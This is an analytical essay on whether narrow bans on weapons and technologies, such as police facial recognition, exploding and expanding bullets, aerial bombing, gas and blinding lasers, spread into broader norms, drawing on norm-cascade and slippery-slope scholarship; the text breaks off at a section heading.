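# Do narrow early prohibitions on AI uses spread into broader norms?

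## What it would mean for a ban to spread

Governments have sometimes banned one use of a new technology and left similar uses alone. They have banned small exploding bullets, lasers built to blind soldiers and, more recently, police use of facial recognition, which is software that identifies or verifies a person by comparing images of faces. A prohibition on one defined weapon, tool or use is a narrow ban. Campaigners for narrow bans on uses of artificial intelligence (AI) want each ban for its own sake, but many also hope that it will come to restrain similar uses that its text does not mention.

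Weapons bans have spread in some cases but not in others. In 1868 a group of mostly European governments renounced small exploding bullets, and in 1899 governments at The Hague appealed to the same sentiments when they renounced bullets that expand inside the body. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind, but in the three decades since they have not extended that ban to any other weapon.

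### How a norm takes hold

The campaigners hope for a norm, a shared expectation about what a certain kind of actor should or should not do. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the best-known account of how governments come to accept norms, divides the life of a norm into three stages.

During emergence, a few committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, did this after the battle of Solferino in 1859. Commanders of the day treated captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Dunant helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and its founders won a treaty that protected medics and the wounded. If norm entrepreneurs persuade enough governments, a norm cascade follows, in which adoption speeds up because others have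 already adopted the norm. Governments then join even without pressure from a movement at home. Their leaders want legitimacy, esteem and a sense of belonging, and the early adopters press the rest with praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions. Internalisation comes last, when people stop arguing about the norm, just as few people now debate whether women should vote.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1996), in *Social Norms and Social Roles*, had already used the phrase "norm cascade" for rapid shifts in what a whole society accepts. In his account, many people follow a norm they privately dislike because breaking it would damage their standing. A small shock reduces that risk and a few people break the norm. Each defection makes the next less risky, until people disapprove of those who still follow the old norm.

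A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. On Finnemore and Sikkink's reading of the evidence, it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. In one of their main cases, women's suffrage, twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls women's rights convention of 1848. That was about a third of the states that then existed, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The landmine ban spread much faster. Sixty governments, again about a third, supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 had signed the treaty by the end of that year.

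Which states adopt a norm matters as well as how many. Some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they made landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. But not every powerful state has to agree. The United States stayed out of the landmine treaty, and the cascade went ahead without it. The political scientist Margarita Petrova, who studied the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, argues that a new norm can spread partly because great powers oppose it.

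Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third figure as a tentative hypothesis, and they admit that scholars had not explained why norms tip or how to predict when. The figure also has no obvious equivalent for cities. The United States alone has some 19,000 municipal governments, and requiring a third of them to adopt bans before calling the spread a cascade would set the bar far too high.

A cascade in this sense means that more governments accept the same norm, as happened with the rejection of landmines. Supporters of a city's ban on police facial recognition may hope that other cities will copy it, or that the same city will go on to restrict software that reads emotions or predicts crime. Either can happen without the other. Finnemore and Sikkink's theory covers the first kind of spread, and they give only one paragraph to how one norm can help a different one gain acceptance.

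### Four questions to ask of a ban

To judge whether a ban has spread, we can ask whether more governments adopted it, whether it was extended to other uses, whether it lasted, and whether it changed what anyone did. These questions often have different answers, so each should be answered separately.

A ban spreads to more adopters when more states, cities or companies take up the same ban. This is the easiest outcome to count, but it also matters who joined. A hundred adopters with no use for a weapon may matter less than three that were producing it.

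A ban spreads to other uses when it leads to limits on a similar use. This can be hard to establish, because a later ban may not have been caused by the first. If a ban leaves similar uses unaffected, whether it holds or fails within its own subject, the result is containment. A contained ban can still succeed, as a ban on blinding lasers does if it prevents soldiers from losing their sight.

Durability is partly a legal matter, since laws lapse, councils amend them and governments withdraw from treaties. But a norm can also weaken while the legal text stays in force. In an interview with IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict, researchers on the nuclear taboo said that scholars once tended to think norms either hold or fail, but have moved towards studying what happens to a norm when people contest it.

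Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish the existence of a norm from behaviour that follows it. Their example is the American government's explanation of why it felt compelled to go on using landmines in South Korea. A government that recognised no norm against landmines would have had nothing to explain. Conversely, a police force that never owned facial recognition software can fully comply with a ban on it without changing its behaviour.

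### How one ban could lead to another

Campaigners can win support for a new rule by linking it to one that people already accept, a tactic called grafting. The political scientist Richard Price used the term in a 1998 study of the landmine campaign, whose organisers linked a ban on mines to the long-accepted duty to spare civilians. He had earlier made a similar argument that the association of gas with poison, which governments already regarded as forbidden, helped to sustain the prohibition on chemical weapons.

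The right link to an existing norm is seldom obvious in advance, and the wrong one can do harm. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how campaigners against female genital mutilation made little progress while the practice was called "female circumcision", because many cultures view male circumcision favorably. The campaigners gained supporters when they began to speak of mutilation and violence against women, which connected the practice to established human rights norms. Campaigners have to choose which similarity to emphasize, and their opponents can emphasize a different one.

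In the lawyers' more formal version, a legal claim persuades partly because it fits existing rules, so a ban on one thing becomes a precedent to argue from. In 2016 China declared its support for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and named the protocol on blinding lasers as the model. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, report the statement and add that China had not defined the weapons it meant, which makes its position hard to assess.

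A ban is easier to extend by analogy when its text gives a general reason. Suppose a council bans police facial recognition and states that people should be able to cross the city without the authorities logging their movements. A later council can apply that reason to cameras that read licence plates. If the first council had only listed the banned software, later councils would have to make the argument from scratch. But Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear and specific norms tend to be more effective, and a sweeping principle may alarm people who would have accepted the narrow rule.

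A successful campaign also leaves behind an organisation, experienced drafters and friendly legislators, who can take on a new target with less effort than newcomers. But a second campaign can still fail. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also organised a powerful movement against alcohol, which never reached its tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the subject made the difference, because norms that protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, or that promise legal equality, cross borders better than others. If so, a ban on a weapon would spread more easily than a ban on software that infers a worker's mood.

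The most detailed catalogue of routes from one decision to another comes from the literature on slippery slopes, where the second decision is usually something to fear. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh uses the term for any situation in which decision A, which you might find appealing, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Campaigners who want a ban to spread are hoping for the same process, except that they favor B. Volokh's running example is the claim that gun registration could lead to gun confiscation. The middle column of the table follows Volokh, and the right-hand column gives an invented parallel.

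| Route | From gun registration to confiscation | From a ban on facial recognition to a ban on licence-plate readers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed attitudes | People come to see gun ownership as a privilege that the state grants | Residents conclude that the council's worry about tracking was sound, and apply it to plates |
| Tolerance of small changes | Each step looks too minor to fight, and the steps add up | The new ban looks like a small amendment to the old one |
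| Political momentum | A win makes gun-control supporters look strong to legislators | Councillors expect the coalition that won once to win again |
| Political power | Onerous rules mean fewer gun owners, and so fewer votes against confiscation | Fewer officers and suppliers have a stake in surveillance technology |
| Lower cost | Officials know which houses to search | The city already has staff who review police technology |
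| Effect of another legal rule | Registration records may supply the probable cause that a search requires | The first law obliges police to disclose new tools, so opponents learn of them in time |

Volokh finds only the last two routes fairly plausible for guns, and expects the answer to differ for other subjects. None of the routes requires a logical connection between A and B. So it is a weak reply to say that anyone can tell a face from a licence plate, because later voters and legislators may not care about the difference.

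How a first ban spreads through people's attitudes depends on why they think it was passed. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, part of a blog version of the article, Volokh describes people who see a law on the books, infer that its justifications are probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on them. If residents think their city banned facial recognition because the software misidentified people, the ban gives them no reason to object to a more accurate tool, but if they think the city banned it because mass tracking is wrong, they have reason to object however accurate the tool is.

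Some supporters of a narrow ban openly want it to lead to a broader one. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, favoured disarming American citizens. He called the assault weapons ban that Congress passed in 1994 purely symbolic and valued it for getting the public used to regulation before eventual confiscation. Congress let the ban lapse in 2004, and a federal ban on handguns never followed.

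### Why a ban might stay where it is

Legislators often win votes for a ban by expressly exempting some uses. An exemption can give a use better standing than it had when it was unregulated, because its defenders can now point out that lawmakers considered it and chose to allow it.

Something similar can happen with no exemption at all. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Nina Tannenwald (1999) studied why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945 and attributed this largely to a taboo. She also noted that the taboo has "permissive effects", because people who regard nuclear weapons as uniquely abhorrent pay less attention to other weapons, which may then escape criticism. In Vietnam, the United States used no nuclear weapons but dropped conventional bombs equivalent in tonnage to dozens of Hiroshima bombs. A ban on one use of AI might likewise make related uses seem more acceptable.

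People who were alarmed about a technology may also lose interest once they hear that the council has dealt with it, and their attention is often a campaign's main asset. Meanwhile other people go on building and using related tools that the ban doesn't cover. Bode and Huelss think this continued building and use matters more than theories like Finnemore and Sikkink's allow. In their view, norms arise from practice as well as from open debate. Armed forces that develop, test and use a weapon decide for themselves what is efficient and suitable, and those working standards may in time be accepted as the right way of doing things. On this account, each year of routine use makes the related tools harder to ban.

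A first ban can also mobilise opponents, because industries and agencies then know that a second may come. Volokh concedes that gun registration might energise gun-rights groups and make them better at blocking later gun controls, or might work so badly that former supporters become sceptical. Fear of a second step can even defeat the first, when swing voters who like the first step reject it because they fear the second. Sponsors of a narrow ban therefore have good reason to promise that it will go no further, and that promise is awkward for anyone who later wants to extend the ban.

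### Telling spread from coincidence

Assurances that a narrow ban will not spread do not always hold. In 1993 the vice-chairwoman of a health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, defended a rule on cigarette machines by saying that the commission was concerned with minors' access to them and that there was no "slippery slope" toward a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* pairs the two episodes, but this proves little about cause, because a commission that disliked smoking could have passed both measures for that reason alone. Volokh acknowledges that it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another.

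Counting the cities that ban a second use after banning a first can overstate how far the first ban spread. Suppose 20 cities ban use A, and 8 of them (40%) also ban use B within five years. Suppose also that among 20 similar cities that never banned A, 6 (30%) ban B over the same period, so many cities were turning against B anyway. The apparent effect of the first ban is the difference between the two groups, 10 percentage points, or two cities out of 20.

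Even the two extra cities may not be an effect of the ban on A. Chance often produces gaps this large in groups this small. If every city had the same 35% likelihood of banning B, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 15 points. Shared politics could also account for the whole gap. Suppose 16 of the cities that banned A have a strong civil liberties movement, against 12 of the others, and that half of all cities with such a movement ban B while no city without one does. That yields exactly 8 and 6 bans on B, with no contribution from the ban on A.

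The comparison can also understate the effect. If some of the 6 cities banned B because they saw their neighbours ban A, the first ban did spread to them, and the comparison wrongly counts them as unaffected.

Real cases rarely come with twenty matched cities, and a worldwide treaty leaves no comparison group at all, so the remaining evidence is the written record. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that norms leave a good one, because people feel obliged to justify following or breaking them. Researchers can check whether the sponsors of the second ban cited the first, whether the same organisations drafted both, and whether wording passed from one to the other. But citations alone are weak evidence, because a negotiator who has already decided to ban B will cite any available precedent. A reluctant government that changed its position because of the earlier ban is much better evidence.

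Governments mostly ban what they can easily do without, which makes bans look more powerful than they are, even in well-documented cases. Suppose a government is considering ten new technologies. Its army and police badly want eight of them, so it bans only the other two. Both bans last, nobody breaks them, and other governments that have just as little use for the two technologies sign up. An observer who studies only bans will find a perfect record and may recommend banning the other eight, though the record is no evidence that those bans would work. For the same reason, a ban is less likely to spread to other uses, because the government may want to keep them.

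A norm's effect is easiest to see in actors who had both the means and a motive to do the forbidden thing but didn't do it. Fear of retaliation could explain much of the restraint over nuclear weapons, so Tannenwald looked at cases where the adversary could not strike back in kind, including the first decade or so after 1945, the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War. Something else must help explain restraint in those cases, and Tannenwald argues that the nuclear taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, though not all of it. For a ban on an AI tool, the equivalent would be a police force that owned the software, solved cases with it and then gave it up.

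## Bans on bullets, balloons and gas, 1868 to 1925

The first modern treaty to ban a weapon concerned a rifle bullet that exploded when it struck something hard, which armies had developed to blow up ammunition wagons. In 1867 the Russians produced a version that also exploded on soft targets, including people, and Tsar Alexander II proposed that governments renounce it. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026), a study for an organisation of European army commanders, reports that scholars still disagree about the tsar's motives. He was reportedly worried about soldiers' well-being, but Russian delegates also said they feared a costly arms race.

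Delegates from sixteen states met in St Petersburg in 1868, and nineteen states eventually signed or joined the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*. They gave up any projectile under 400 grams that was explosive or carried inflammable material. The weight limit was an arbitrary line between rifle bullets and artillery shells, and armies intended to keep the shells. Prussia had asked for wider negotiations, but Britain and France were reluctant to accept a broader rule. The British delegation argued that regulation would hold back weapons development, and that it was unwise to regulate inventions nobody could foresee.

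The delegates agreed on a general reason in the preamble. They wrote that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's armed forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve it. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", or make their death inevitable, go beyond this aim and therefore violate the laws of humanity. An exploding bullet hits only one soldier, whom an ordinary bullet would already disable, so the extra injury achieves nothing. An artillery shell can disable a whole group, so on this reasoning it remained acceptable.

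In the final clause the delegates reserved the right to reach a further understanding whenever someone drew up a "precise proposition" about future weapons. They thus expected others to extend the rule, but each extension would need its own negotiation. Their promise applied only to wars among themselves and lapsed if an outsider joined either side. Britain had pressed for this limit, according to Percy and Renic's article *A matter of time* (*International Affairs*, 2025). The limit left Britain free to fire exploding bullets in its colonial wars.

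### From exploding to expanding bullets

A soft lead bullet flattens when it hits a body and can leave a wound much like the wound from an exploding bullet. Sweden made this argument at a conference in Brussels in 1874 and proposed applying the 1868 declaration to such bullets. Most bullets of the time were soft lead, and the proposal failed because switching to a harder metal would have cost too much.

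Over the next two decades armies switched to jacketed bullets for technical reasons. Smokeless powder drove bullets with much greater force, and a soft lead bullet needed a hard metal jacket to withstand it. Jacketed bullets generally kept their shape and made smaller, cleaner wounds, so some people called them "humanitarian". By the 1890s most European armies could renounce expanding bullets without losing much militarily.

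British soldiers complained that their new bullet passed straight through attackers without stopping them, and in 1895 the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, modified it to expand on impact. British forces used expanding bullets on the north-west frontier of India and in Sudan, and newspapers printed graphic pictures of the wounds. In *Bullets That Do Not Kill*, Abbenhuis (2026) argues that this press frenzy helped to justify the later ban. An earlier article by Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth, *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers*, attributes the ban largely to the media spectacle.

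In 1898 critics suggested in the British Parliament that the dum-dum bullet broke international law. The government had a good answer on the text of the 1868 declaration, since the bullet contained no explosive, but found it much harder to rebut the charge that the bullet violated its spirit. The historian Edward Spiers, whom Percy and Renic cite, called the government's justifications "tortuous to the point of absurdity".

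Governments met at The Hague the following year at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II. The Swiss and Dutch delegations added expanding bullets to the tsar's programme. The arguments for a ban closely followed the 1868 preamble. A Dutch delegate said that small-calibre rifles were enough to stop an attack, and the Austrian delegate called the wounds from expanding bullets uselessly cruel. The president of the commission handling the question reminded the British that they had approved very similar language in St Petersburg.

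The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, said that the public in England would never tolerate a projectile that caused useless suffering, but he argued that soldiers in colonial wars faced a "savage" enemy who kept charging after two or three ordinary bullets had gone through him. He also attacked the evidence. A German surgeon, Paul von Bruns, had published gruesome results from firing expanding bullets into animal carcasses, but British critics pointed out that he had used soft-nosed Mauser bullets made in Germany rather than dum-dums. The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, objected that nobody had tried to prove the dum-dum needlessly cruel. The conference voted for the ban by 22 to 2, with only Britain and the United States against. The analogy with exploding bullets had persuaded delegates who had seen little evidence about the dum-dum itself.

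The ban was easier to agree on because the other delegations gave up very little. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, notes that few armies besides Britain's used expanding bullets in combat, so a ban offered diplomats an easy achievement. Some British commentators accused rival powers of using the conference to take away a useful British weapon. William Conant Church, who edited the American *Army and Navy Journal*, called the Russians hypocrites and cited an English writer's claim that Russia's newest rifle bullet made worse wounds than the dum-dum. The surgeon Alexander Ogston argued that a bullet's weight and speed did most of the damage, whatever its casing. If so, the delegates had banned a design that mattered mainly to Britain and left equally destructive bullets lawful.

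The ban nevertheless changed British policy. Britain refused to sign in 1899 but went back to its older jacketed bullet for the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, and hardly any newspaper defended the dum-dum during the war. By the time Britain accepted the declaration in 1907, it had dropped all plans to use expanding bullets in combat. Percy and Renic attribute this to concern for Britain's reputation and note that some officers still wanted the bullet. The selection effect cannot explain this case, because Britain owned the weapon, had used it and had publicly argued that it needed it.

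This evidence is limited because the Boers were mostly of European descent, and Ardagh had defended the dum-dum only for wars against other peoples. Friedrich von Esmarch, a German surgeon who appealed to the conference for a ban, thought the bullets might be excusable against "fanatical barbarians". Chas also describes how the British government had to manage its propaganda about expanding ammunition after 1899, in colonial and other settings, which suggests it did not give up the bullets all at once.

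### Balloons and aircraft

The Hague delegates of 1899 issued two further declarations, one against dropping explosives from balloons and one against gas shells. The preambles of both again referred to the 1868 declaration. All three bans therefore drew on that declaration, but they fared very differently.

The balloon ban was to last only five years. Delegates objected to balloons because crews could not aim accurately from them, and they expected someone to build a steerable balloon soon. Better engineering could therefore remove their objection. It was unlikely to do the same for expanding bullets, because the wound that delegates objected to was what made the bullets useful.

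Austria-Hungary, France, Germany, Italy and Russia all ratified the balloon ban, but Britain refused. Lord Wolseley, a British commander, thought bombing from balloons could help a small army make up for its size. When a second conference considered renewing the ban in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and opposed renewal, while Britain, now afraid that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy, supported it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907*, China, Britain and the United States were the only major powers to ratify the renewed ban. It was to run until the end of a third peace conference, which never took place, so it has never formally expired.

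The 1907 conference also amended the rules of land warfare so that the existing ban on bombarding undefended towns applied "by whatever means", which included attack from the air. In November 1911 an Italian airman dropped bombs in Libya, and by the end of the First World War every major belligerent had bombed enemy cities. France defended its first large-scale air raid on German factories, in 1915, by saying that the factories made poison gas. It evidently believed that it owed an explanation, much as the American government did over landmines in South Korea, but it still carried out the raid.

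After the war the major powers appointed a commission of jurists to update the law. Its Hague Rules of Air Warfare of 1923 would have forbidden bombing to terrorise civilians, destroy non-military private property or injure non-combatants. The powers never adopted them. At the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934 the United States proposed abolishing bombers. The proposal failed, partly because some delegates feared that countries could use civil aircraft as bombers. Governments pledged to avoid civilian targets early in the Second World War and then bombed cities on an enormous scale. They did not agree on treaty rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, 78 years after the balloon ban.

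### Gas

The 1899 gas declaration covered projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army yet had such shells. The American delegate, Admiral Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused to condemn a weapon nobody had shown to be cruel, but most governments presumed gas was not essential and found it easy to renounce.

The ban on gas projectiles failed in the First World War. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders, which Germany could argue were not projectiles and so not covered. Both sides later fired gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade. In 1925 governments adopted the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war whatever the means of delivery. They could still make, store and transfer gas, and many signed with major reservations, commonly keeping the right to reply to gas with gas. They also agreed to extend the prohibition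 to bacteriological weapons, the clearest case in this period of governments applying an existing ban to a different kind of weapon.

People disagree about how much the 1899 ban on gas, which was broken in the First World War, contributed to the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, attributes the protocol to the gas attacks at Ypres, which showed that existing law was inadequate. Richard Price argues that the norm against gas lasted and grew stronger despite widespread violation because the 1899 conference had already brought gas under legal rules. His explanation seems incomplete, because bombing was also subject to an early rule and caused wartime horror, yet it was never effectively controlled. A likely difference is that bombers became central to how the major powers planned to fight and gas did not. Trabucco observes that attempts to ban a technology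 usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Even for gas, governments took until 1993 to agree on a treaty that banned production and possession and provided for inspections.

### The "gravitational pull" of early rules

Percy and Renic offer the strongest scholarly case that narrow early bans spread. They argue that campaigners who want to ban a weapon before its use have no victims to point to, so they rely on grafting, using old law as the "construction materials" for new law. Governments rarely deregulate a weapon once they have regulated it, so the old law remains available. An early rule therefore exerts a "gravitational pull" on similar technologies, even if the rule is partial, flawed or cynical. On this view, we should judge a ban both by its direct effect and by what later lawmakers built on it.

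The dum-dum ban fits this account well. Without the 1868 preamble, critics in Parliament would have had no British promise to quote, and Ardagh would have been freer to reject the principle. But Sweden could quote the same preamble in 1874, when it was only six years old, and did so without success. By 1899 the wording had not changed, but most armies had much less to give up by accepting a ban. The precedent seems to have shaped the argument and put pressure on a reluctant Britain, while the new jacketed bullets made a majority for the ban possible.

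The article uses three cases: exploding bullets, aerial bombing and blinding lasers. Percy and Renic chose them from the few weapons that governments have tried to regulate in advance, to show different degrees of success. An announcement of a talk by Renic at the University of Oxford describes a larger project with six cases, which also covers rules made during and after a weapon's spread. A handful of cases can show how a precedent works but not how often precedents succeed. These cases are also not fully independent, because the delegates who banned bombing from balloons were copying the 1868 declaration. A better test would also include weapons that governments banned late, with no early rule to build on.

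The long time horizon is a bigger problem. Percy and Renic argue that a weapons rule's success cannot be judged in the short term, and they count the balloon ban as useful groundwork for what followed. But governments had many other reasons to write rules about bombing over those 78 years, which included two world wars. If any later rule on the same subject can be credited to an early ban, almost no early ban will ever count as a failure. Percy and Renic apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. They concede that the campaign for a pre-emptive ban appears to have foundered, but suggest that its failures may contribute to later success. They may be right, but it is hard to name anything that could happen in the next few decades that would prove them wrong.

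Percy and Renic do have some evidence that the air rules mattered before 1977. The League of Nations invoked the unadopted 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law, which binds states through general practice, when it considered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The rules gave people a standard for condemning bombing but did very little to restrain it. A campaigner who wants a ban in order to protect people should give that failure more weight than Percy and Renic do.

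### How armies now read the bullet rules

In an earlier paper, *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) examined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying. Three prohibited mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the fourth required states to declare war. They found that none had simply disappeared. Governments had reinterpreted or replaced some, and others had become obsolete. They attribute this resilience to the larger structure of rules that each norm belongs to, and they reject compliance as the best measure of a norm's strength.

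The 1868 ban on exploding bullets has survived in a narrower form. Armies needed explosive rounds against aircraft and vehicles, and from the First World War onwards they adopted many that weighed less than 400 grams. Since the Vietnam War they have also widely used launcher-fired 40 mm grenades. Taken literally, the 1868 text forbids all of these, but other governments rarely protested. The International Committee of the Red Cross now reads the rule as a ban on shooting people with bullets that explode inside the human body. The British military manual condemns explosive rounds designed solely for use against personnel, but accepts that rounds meant for vehicles may also wound soldiers. The legal scholar Tom Ruys, whom Trobec discusses, thinks the ban now covers only explosive bullets meant for a single enemy.

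Percy and Renic write that the rule on explosive bullets has gone mostly unchallenged, which is hard to reconcile with this history. Still, even the narrowest reading of the rule covers the bullet that worried Alexander II. Trobec concludes that the rule has adapted to changes in warfare and kept its humanitarian core.

Whether the exploding-bullet rule survived depends partly on definitions. Percy and Sandholtz treat a norm as dead only if it no longer exists in any form, and few norms could count as dead by that definition. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, distinguish abolishing a norm from limiting it, and argue from six case studies that even formerly strong norms can be abolished. The rule looks like a case of limitation, since armies kept the prohibition where they lost little by it and stopped applying it where they wanted the weapon.

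The general principle has lasted better than the specific ban the delegates attached it to. The American military, for example, must review whether any new bullet would cause unnecessary suffering before adopting it. Governments have also used the principle to prohibit weapons that injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect.

The rule on expanding bullets has also held up better than the one on exploding bullets. In the First World War each side accused the other of using illegal bullets, although *Expanding Bullets* (Cornish, 2015) notes that advances in ammunition had by then made the definition very subjective. *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets* (Coupland and Loye, 2003) describes the treaty as widely respected and now part of customary law. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty made the use of such bullets a war crime in 1998, and the court's member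 states extended the crime to civil wars in 2010.

The United States has never accepted the rule in this form. Its Law of War Manual treats an expanding bullet as unlawful only if its makers intended it to cause superfluous injury, and a 2013 government review reaffirmed that the 1899 ban is not customary law. A footnote in the manual cites Crozier's complaint at The Hague that delegates had condemned the dum-dum without evidence.

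The 1899 ban on expanding bullets applies only to war and has not spread to policing. Police forces around the world commonly use these bullets, which stop an attacker quickly and are less likely to pass through the body or ricochet. Since the turn of this century, according to Trobec, some governments and legal scholars have begun to accept that soldiers may also use them in "police like" operations.

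## The ban on blinding lasers, 1986 to today

By the 1980s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and Sweden and Switzerland feared that someone would soon build a laser to destroy soldiers' eyesight. In 1986 they asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering, the principle behind the 1868 ban on exploding bullets. A few governments with an interest in such weapons objected, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden had no more success at the UN General Assembly that year or the next. It had first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, an article in the trade magazine Laser Focus World.

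Governments adopted a ban nine years later, in October 1995. The fullest account of how the ban came about is Louise Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for the ban, and she took part in the talks.

### From science fiction to a weapon for sale

Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of experts. Opponents of regulation argued that a soldier was better off blinded than killed, so one meeting compared blindness with other battle injuries and studied its psychological effects. Officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding with lasers, but the great majority wanted a specific rule.

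Their governments were harder to interest. Many officials readily accepted that the law should protect civilians, but not that it should limit the harm soldiers could do to each other in battle. Lasers were a particularly hard case because a soldier could aim them precisely and they did not kill.

The campaign against landmines gave the ICRC an opportunity to seek a ban on blinding lasers. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty to which governments can add protocols on particular weapons. The conference was meant to tighten the rules on mines, and its agenda left room for a new protocol only because Sweden kept pressing for it. The European Parliament, the Organisation of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union all endorsed a laser ban while discussing landmines.

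The ICRC had no victims of laser weapons to show, so in September 1994 it published a brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover. This was a clear example of grafting, or linking a new norm to an accepted one, since governments had just agreed to ban chemical weapons. Medical associations, organisations of blind people and veterans' groups joined the call for a ban. By January 1995, 25 governments supported a protocol, and only the United States had opposed it openly in the preparatory talks. But the review conference was likely to work by consensus, so a single opponent could block the ban.

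In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its sales leaflet said that one major use was to injure or "dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Meanwhile the US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers would mount on an M16 rifle. Its stated purpose was to jam optical equipment, but it could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck recalls that these developments seemed discouraging but helped, because they shook officials who had believed such weapons were far in the future.

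American military lawyers had concluded that deliberately blinding soldiers with lasers was lawful. Human Rights Watch challenged that view in 1995 and documented ten American laser programmes, some of them dormant. It also reported that the United States had sent two laser weapons, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War but had not used them. In July 1995, 51 members of Congress wrote to Secretary of Defense William Perry in support of a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and supported negotiations for a ban.

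The pressure on Perry came from Congress, the press and campaigners at home, and there is little sign that the comparison with gas persuaded the Pentagon. Rich countries had another reason to agree, because the ICRC's experts had said any monopoly on these weapons would last 20 or 30 years at most. The ICRC told the conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Perry also gave up very little. His announcement called other laser systems "absolutely vital to our modern military" and praised them for helping to spare civilians.

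### What the protocol prohibits

Governments adopted the new rule as Protocol IV to the 1980 convention. Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. It also forbids governments to transfer them to anyone.

The negotiators based their definition largely on Perry's announcement, but they disagreed about the word "specifically". The American delegation thought it covered a laser with several functions, one of which was to blind. The French delegation took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any blinding laser with a second purpose. The ICRC urged them not to let the ban depend on an ambiguous word. The negotiators agreed to spell out the American reading, so the ban covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

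Most delegations also wanted a rule against using any laser to blind people. Britain and the United States objected that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could face war crimes charges. The British said they would have to restrict their ordinary lasers, which would make other weapons less accurate. The German delegation replied that the concern should be the potential victims of blinding, not potential war criminals. The compromise, Article 2, requires governments to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid permanently blinding people with their other lasers.

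Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers. During private talks on the evening of 3 October, a few delegations added that this includes lasers used against optical equipment. The addition is troublesome because a laser aimed at a soldier's binoculars leaves them unharmed and blinds the soldier. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is deliberate, so the exemption cannot cover it. But the definition in Article 1 does not protect the soldier either, because it covers only "unenhanced vision", a phrase the Americans had proposed in order to leave out systems for countering optics.

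Article 4 defines permanent blindness by a standard eye-chart score. A specialist in laser injuries told delegates that the score measures how blurred a person's sight is, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. Some delegations insisted on keeping a number so they could tell when someone had broken the rule. One added that its weapons designers also needed it.

Ten states also wanted to ban the production of blinding lasers. Four opposed this, arguing that a production ban would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. The conference left the ban out, so the protocol does not prohibit production.

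| What stays lawful | What it does | Why the ban does not reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Rangefinders and target designators | Measure the distance to a target or mark it for a guided weapon | Their makers do not design them to blind, and Article 3 exempts accidental injuries |
| Dazzlers | Overwhelm a person's sight for a short time | The blindness is temporary |
| Anti-sensor lasers | Jam or damage cameras and sights | Article 3 expressly mentions optical equipment |
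| High-energy lasers | Burn drones, vehicles or, in principle, people | Their purpose is to destroy or kill, not to blind |
| Making and storing blinding lasers | Keeps the banned weapon available | Article 1 covers only use and transfer |

Armies using any of these lasers must still obey the general laws of war and take the precautions in Article 2.

### Who joined, and what changed

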